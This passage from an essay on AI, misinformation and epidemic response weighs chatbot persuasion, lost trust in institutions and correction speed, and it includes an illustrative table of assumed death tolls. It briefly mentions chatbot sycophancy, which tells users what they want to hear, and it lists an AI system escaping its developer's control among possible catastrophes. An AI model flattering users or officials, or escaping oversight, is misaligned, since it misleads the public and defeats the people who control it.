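Seger and her colleagues developed their analysis through workshops on invented crises. Such workshops can show how a response might fail and which weaknesses officials have overlooked, but not how likely the failure is or how much of it AI would cause.

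### What AI could change at each link

AI makes misleading text, pictures and video almost free to produce. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that this will change little, because demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Anyone who wants it can already find more than they could read. The Fazze network fits this argument, since its operators had plenty of material and almost no audience. Lower production costs also help honest publishers. For example, a health agency could publish a change to its advice in forty languages on the same day.

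Exposure might rise if AI-run accounts befriended people and later fed them false claims, which Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as speculative. It might fall if people asked a chatbot about a disease instead of scrolling through a feed. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint, predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits and that most people will continue to see little political news. That seems likely in ordinary times, but in the first weeks of an epidemic even people who avoid the news look for it.

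The persuasive effect of one exposure could change the most, since conversations with AI have shifted opinions far more than single posts have. In remarks carried by Brewminate, Sacha Altay, one of the sceptics, said the effects in experiments with voters were much bigger than those of classic campaigns and closer to those of experts talking with people one on one. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments that put the cost of persuading a voter at $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. At those prices, a government could in principle persuade a million people for $48 million to $75 million. But it would first have to get them to talk to the chatbot, and the experimenters found that traditional methods still scale better.

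Trust in institutions could fall without anyone using AI to deceive. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, worries more about governments and news organisations using AI carelessly. Many people already expect AI to make these institutions worse. For example, a health agency's chatbot could give parents the wrong dose. But people who lose trust in an agency can still cooperate if they get the same advice elsewhere. Many Americans now get it from doctors' associations, and a chatbot could be another source.

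AI could also speed up correction, because people can ask a chatbot about a rumour within minutes of seeing it. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) used generative AI to prepare people for false claims, through either articles or chatbot conversations. But a chatbot that relied on an agency's outdated page would delay a correction for everyone who asked.

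### Changing one link at a time

The calculation below gives a rough idea of how much each change might matter. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen so that the starting point resembles the Facebook estimate. In an imaginary country, 200 million adults each see three vaccine-sceptical items during an epidemic. Each item lowers a reader's intention to get vaccinated by 0.8 percentage points, and half of the lost intentions become lasting refusals. For every 1,000 people who refuse, three die whom the vaccine would have saved:

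*200 million × 3 × 0.008 × 0.5 × 0.003 = 7,200 deaths*

Each row changes one link and leaves the others alone.

| Link | Assumed change | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | 7,200 |
| Cost of production | Ten times as much sceptical content, but people see only 10% more of it | 7,900 |
| Exposure | Each adult sees six items, not three | 14,400 |
| Persuasive effect, harmful | 10 million adults also talk to a chatbot that lowers their intention by 10 points | 8,700 |
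| Persuasive effect, helpful | 60 million adults also talk to a chatbot that raises their intention by 5 points | 2,700 |
| Trust in institutions | Another 2% of adults refuse because they no longer trust the agency | 19,200 |
| Speed of correction | Faster corrections prevent a quarter of the views | 5,400 |

The loss of trust does the most harm. At 2%, it means 4 million more refusals, compared with 2.4 million from all the sceptical items at the starting point. Researchers also have the least evidence for this link, so its number is the least certain in the table.

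The row for production depends on attention being limited. If it isn't, and ten times as much content doubled what people saw, the result would match the row for exposure. The row for correction is probably too optimistic, because fact-checkers had not flagged most of the content that lowered vaccination intentions in 2021, and much of it was true.

A disease ten times as deadly would multiply every figure by ten if people behaved the same way, though more would presumably want the vaccine. The links would also affect one another in practice. For example, people who distrust an agency are less likely to believe its corrections, so a fall in trust would make faster correction less useful.

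### The dispute over AI and misinformation

Simon, Altay and Mercier have another reason for thinking that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. Most people see far more reliable content than misleading content, and AI can improve both. They argue that for misinformation to benefit more overall, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content. If 49 of every 50 items someone reads are reliable, making each of those 49 about 0.2% more persuasive would offset making the misleading one 10% more persuasive.

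This argument works only if the reliable items people read counter the false ones, and most reliable items are about something else, such as football, and do nothing to correct a false claim about a vaccine. The argument also assumes that mainstream news is safe, but the most viewed vaccine-sceptical link in early 2021 came from the Chicago Tribune. If AI helped editors write more alarming headlines, it could do harm without adding to what Simon, Altay and Mercier count as misinformation.

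Simon, Altay and Mercier did not examine in detail the mistakes that chatbots make when well-meaning people use them, because they saw no clear way for such mistakes to spread and cause serious harm. That was reasonable in 2023. Now that so many people ask chatbots about health, a mistake can reach many of them without anyone sharing it. They also warned that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more damage elsewhere.

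Their prediction has held up fairly well for elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the elections of 2024 and concluded that AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted, and that politicians' own willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more. However, an election is a poor model for an epidemic, because most voters have had party loyalties for years, whereas nobody has a settled opinion about a disease that appeared last month. Simon now accepts that AI can change people's minds, but is unsure whether the results of experiments with paid participants would carry over to ordinary use.

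The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts with the backing of about 30 countries, acknowledges that AI-generated content can persuade people as well as human writing does in experiments. But it found limited evidence that malicious actors were using AI to manipulate people, or that internet users shared such content widely, according to The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026). It also cites a study in which 77% of participants mistook ChatGPT's text for human writing, which is one reason evidence of manipulation may be hard to find. Although Facebook had detected the accounts used in the Pentagon's campaign against Sinovac's vaccine, the campaign remained secret for about three years after it ended.

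The Safety Report's finding on manipulation also covers only part of the risk in an epidemic. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report classes manipulation as malicious use and treats malfunctions separately. A chatbot that repeated last month's mask advice after it had changed would be malfunctioning, and could do harm even if nobody used it to manipulate people.

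Several writers expect AI to improve public reasoning. The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the public and that language models shift it back, an effect he calls "technocratising" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). He compares chatbots to the expert bureaus that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts and explain them to citizens (Hvylya, *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*). In Vox, Eric Levitz also suggests that AI may partly reverse the effects of social media by making credentialed experts more influential.

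John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tested this idea using tens of thousands of survey answers about policy and society. He found that the most widely used chatbots all nudged people from extreme positions towards moderate ones closer to expert opinion, although Grok also leaned to the centre-right. The test drew on existing answers, so it is better evidence of which way chatbots steer a conversation than of how much they change real users' views.

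In *Pro-social media*, Matthews calls chatbots a "converging" medium, one that brings people's pictures of reality closer together, as American network television did from the 1950s. He acknowledges that the networks' shared picture was often slanted. For example, the head of CBS fired a reporter in 1961 for siding with civil rights activists. Matthews's main doubt about chatbots is that sycophancy could give each user a different picture of reality, though he thinks it affects only a minority of users after long conversations.

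If these writers are right, AI lacks the feature of social media that matters most, and the argument from COVID-19 fails. But moving the public towards expert opinion helps only when the experts are right and people can tell who the experts are. The CDC was wrong about masks in March 2020. In 2026, a chatbot that deferred to the CDC would give parents different advice from one that deferred to the American Academy of Pediatrics.

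### Where AI differs from social media

Millions of people write the posts on social media, but a few companies develop most of the chatbots that people use. If the leading developers make the same choice, their chatbots can make similar mistakes. That seems to have happened when they added web search and their chatbots stopped declining questions about the news. The Decoder links these changes to the rise in false answers that NewsGuard found. But mistakes are also easier to fix, because a developer can correct an answer for every future user at once, whereas Facebook's moderators had to track down copies of *Plandemic* page by page.

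Correcting a chatbot's next answer does not help people who acted on the previous one. Many developers keep records of conversations, so they could send a correction to users who had asked about the same subject, though this would raise privacy concerns. Central control over chatbots' answers is also a temptation for governments. Officials who wanted to suppress a claim in 2021 had to press platforms about large numbers of posts, but with chatbots they might need to influence only a few companies.

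Those companies also don't control every persuasive model. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports a warning from Hackenburg and his colleagues that groups with little computing power could train their own persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on the largest models. Such groups would still need an audience, as Fazze did.

Chatbots also cause fewer accidental exposures than feeds, because a feed can show an alarming headline to someone with no interest in vaccines, while a chatbot usually responds only when asked. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to get vaccinated tomorrow is probably undecided and about to act, so a wrong answer could matter more than a headline seen in passing. This difference in exposure is also shrinking, because users on X ask Grok to settle arguments in public threads, where other readers see the answer without having asked.

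Finally, health agencies can use AI too. In the Chinese trial, a chatbot helped willing parents book HPV vaccinations for their daughters. Agencies could also use anonymous records of the questions people ask to learn what worries them, and answer a new rumour before it spreads widely. During COVID-19, agencies had to buy advertisements or hope that people would notice their posts among everything else in a feed. A chatbot lets them answer individual questions at any hour, though it can't replace trust they have lost.

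### Which other catastrophes depend on the public

Demos, a British think tank, groups pandemics with climate change, economic collapse and election interference as crises that call for coordinated public action. These crises require very different things from the public, so COVID-19 is a better guide to some than to others.

| Catastrophe | What the response needs from the public | How good a guide COVID-19 is |
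|---|---|---|
| Another pandemic | Millions of people take a vaccine, wear masks or stay at home | Good |
| Hurricane or wildfire | Residents leave in time | Fairly good |
| Global food shortage after a huge volcanic eruption | People accept rationing and don't hoard | Fairly good |
| Run on the banks | Depositors leave their money where it is | Partial |
| Climate change | Voters accept costs for decades | Partial |
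| Asteroid on course for Earth | Very little, if a mission can deflect it | Poor |
| Accidental nuclear launch | Almost nothing | Poor |
| AI system that escapes its developer's control | Probably little at first | Poor |

A false rumour could do more damage to a bank than to a vaccination campaign. If depositors believe that others are about to withdraw their money, each has a good reason to withdraw first, and a sound bank can fail within days. But someone who hears a false rumour about a vaccine can still change their mind the following month. The effect of online content on COVID-19 vaccination may therefore understate what similar content could do in a financial panic.

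Climate change is slower than COVID-19 and more political. A household can't see whether cutting its own emissions worked, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Misinformation would do harm mainly by changing which laws voters accept, so studies of elections may be a better guide than studies of vaccination.

At the other extreme, International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* mentions that people might stop an asteroid with "a well-aimed rocket or two". A few thousand engineers and officials could do that even if half the public believed the asteroid was a hoax. Public opinion would matter only if people voted to cancel the mission or had to evacuate because it failed. An accidental nuclear launch would leave even less time for public opinion to matter, since leaders might have only minutes to decide.

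The history of AIDS in South Africa offers some guidance on disasters of this kind, while COVID-19 offers little. False claims that reached South Africa's president led to more deaths than any estimate attributes to vaccine-sceptical posts during COVID-19. In a catastrophe that officials and experts must handle, what AI tells the public may matter less than what it tells a few hundred people in government, including whether it agrees with them when they are wrong.
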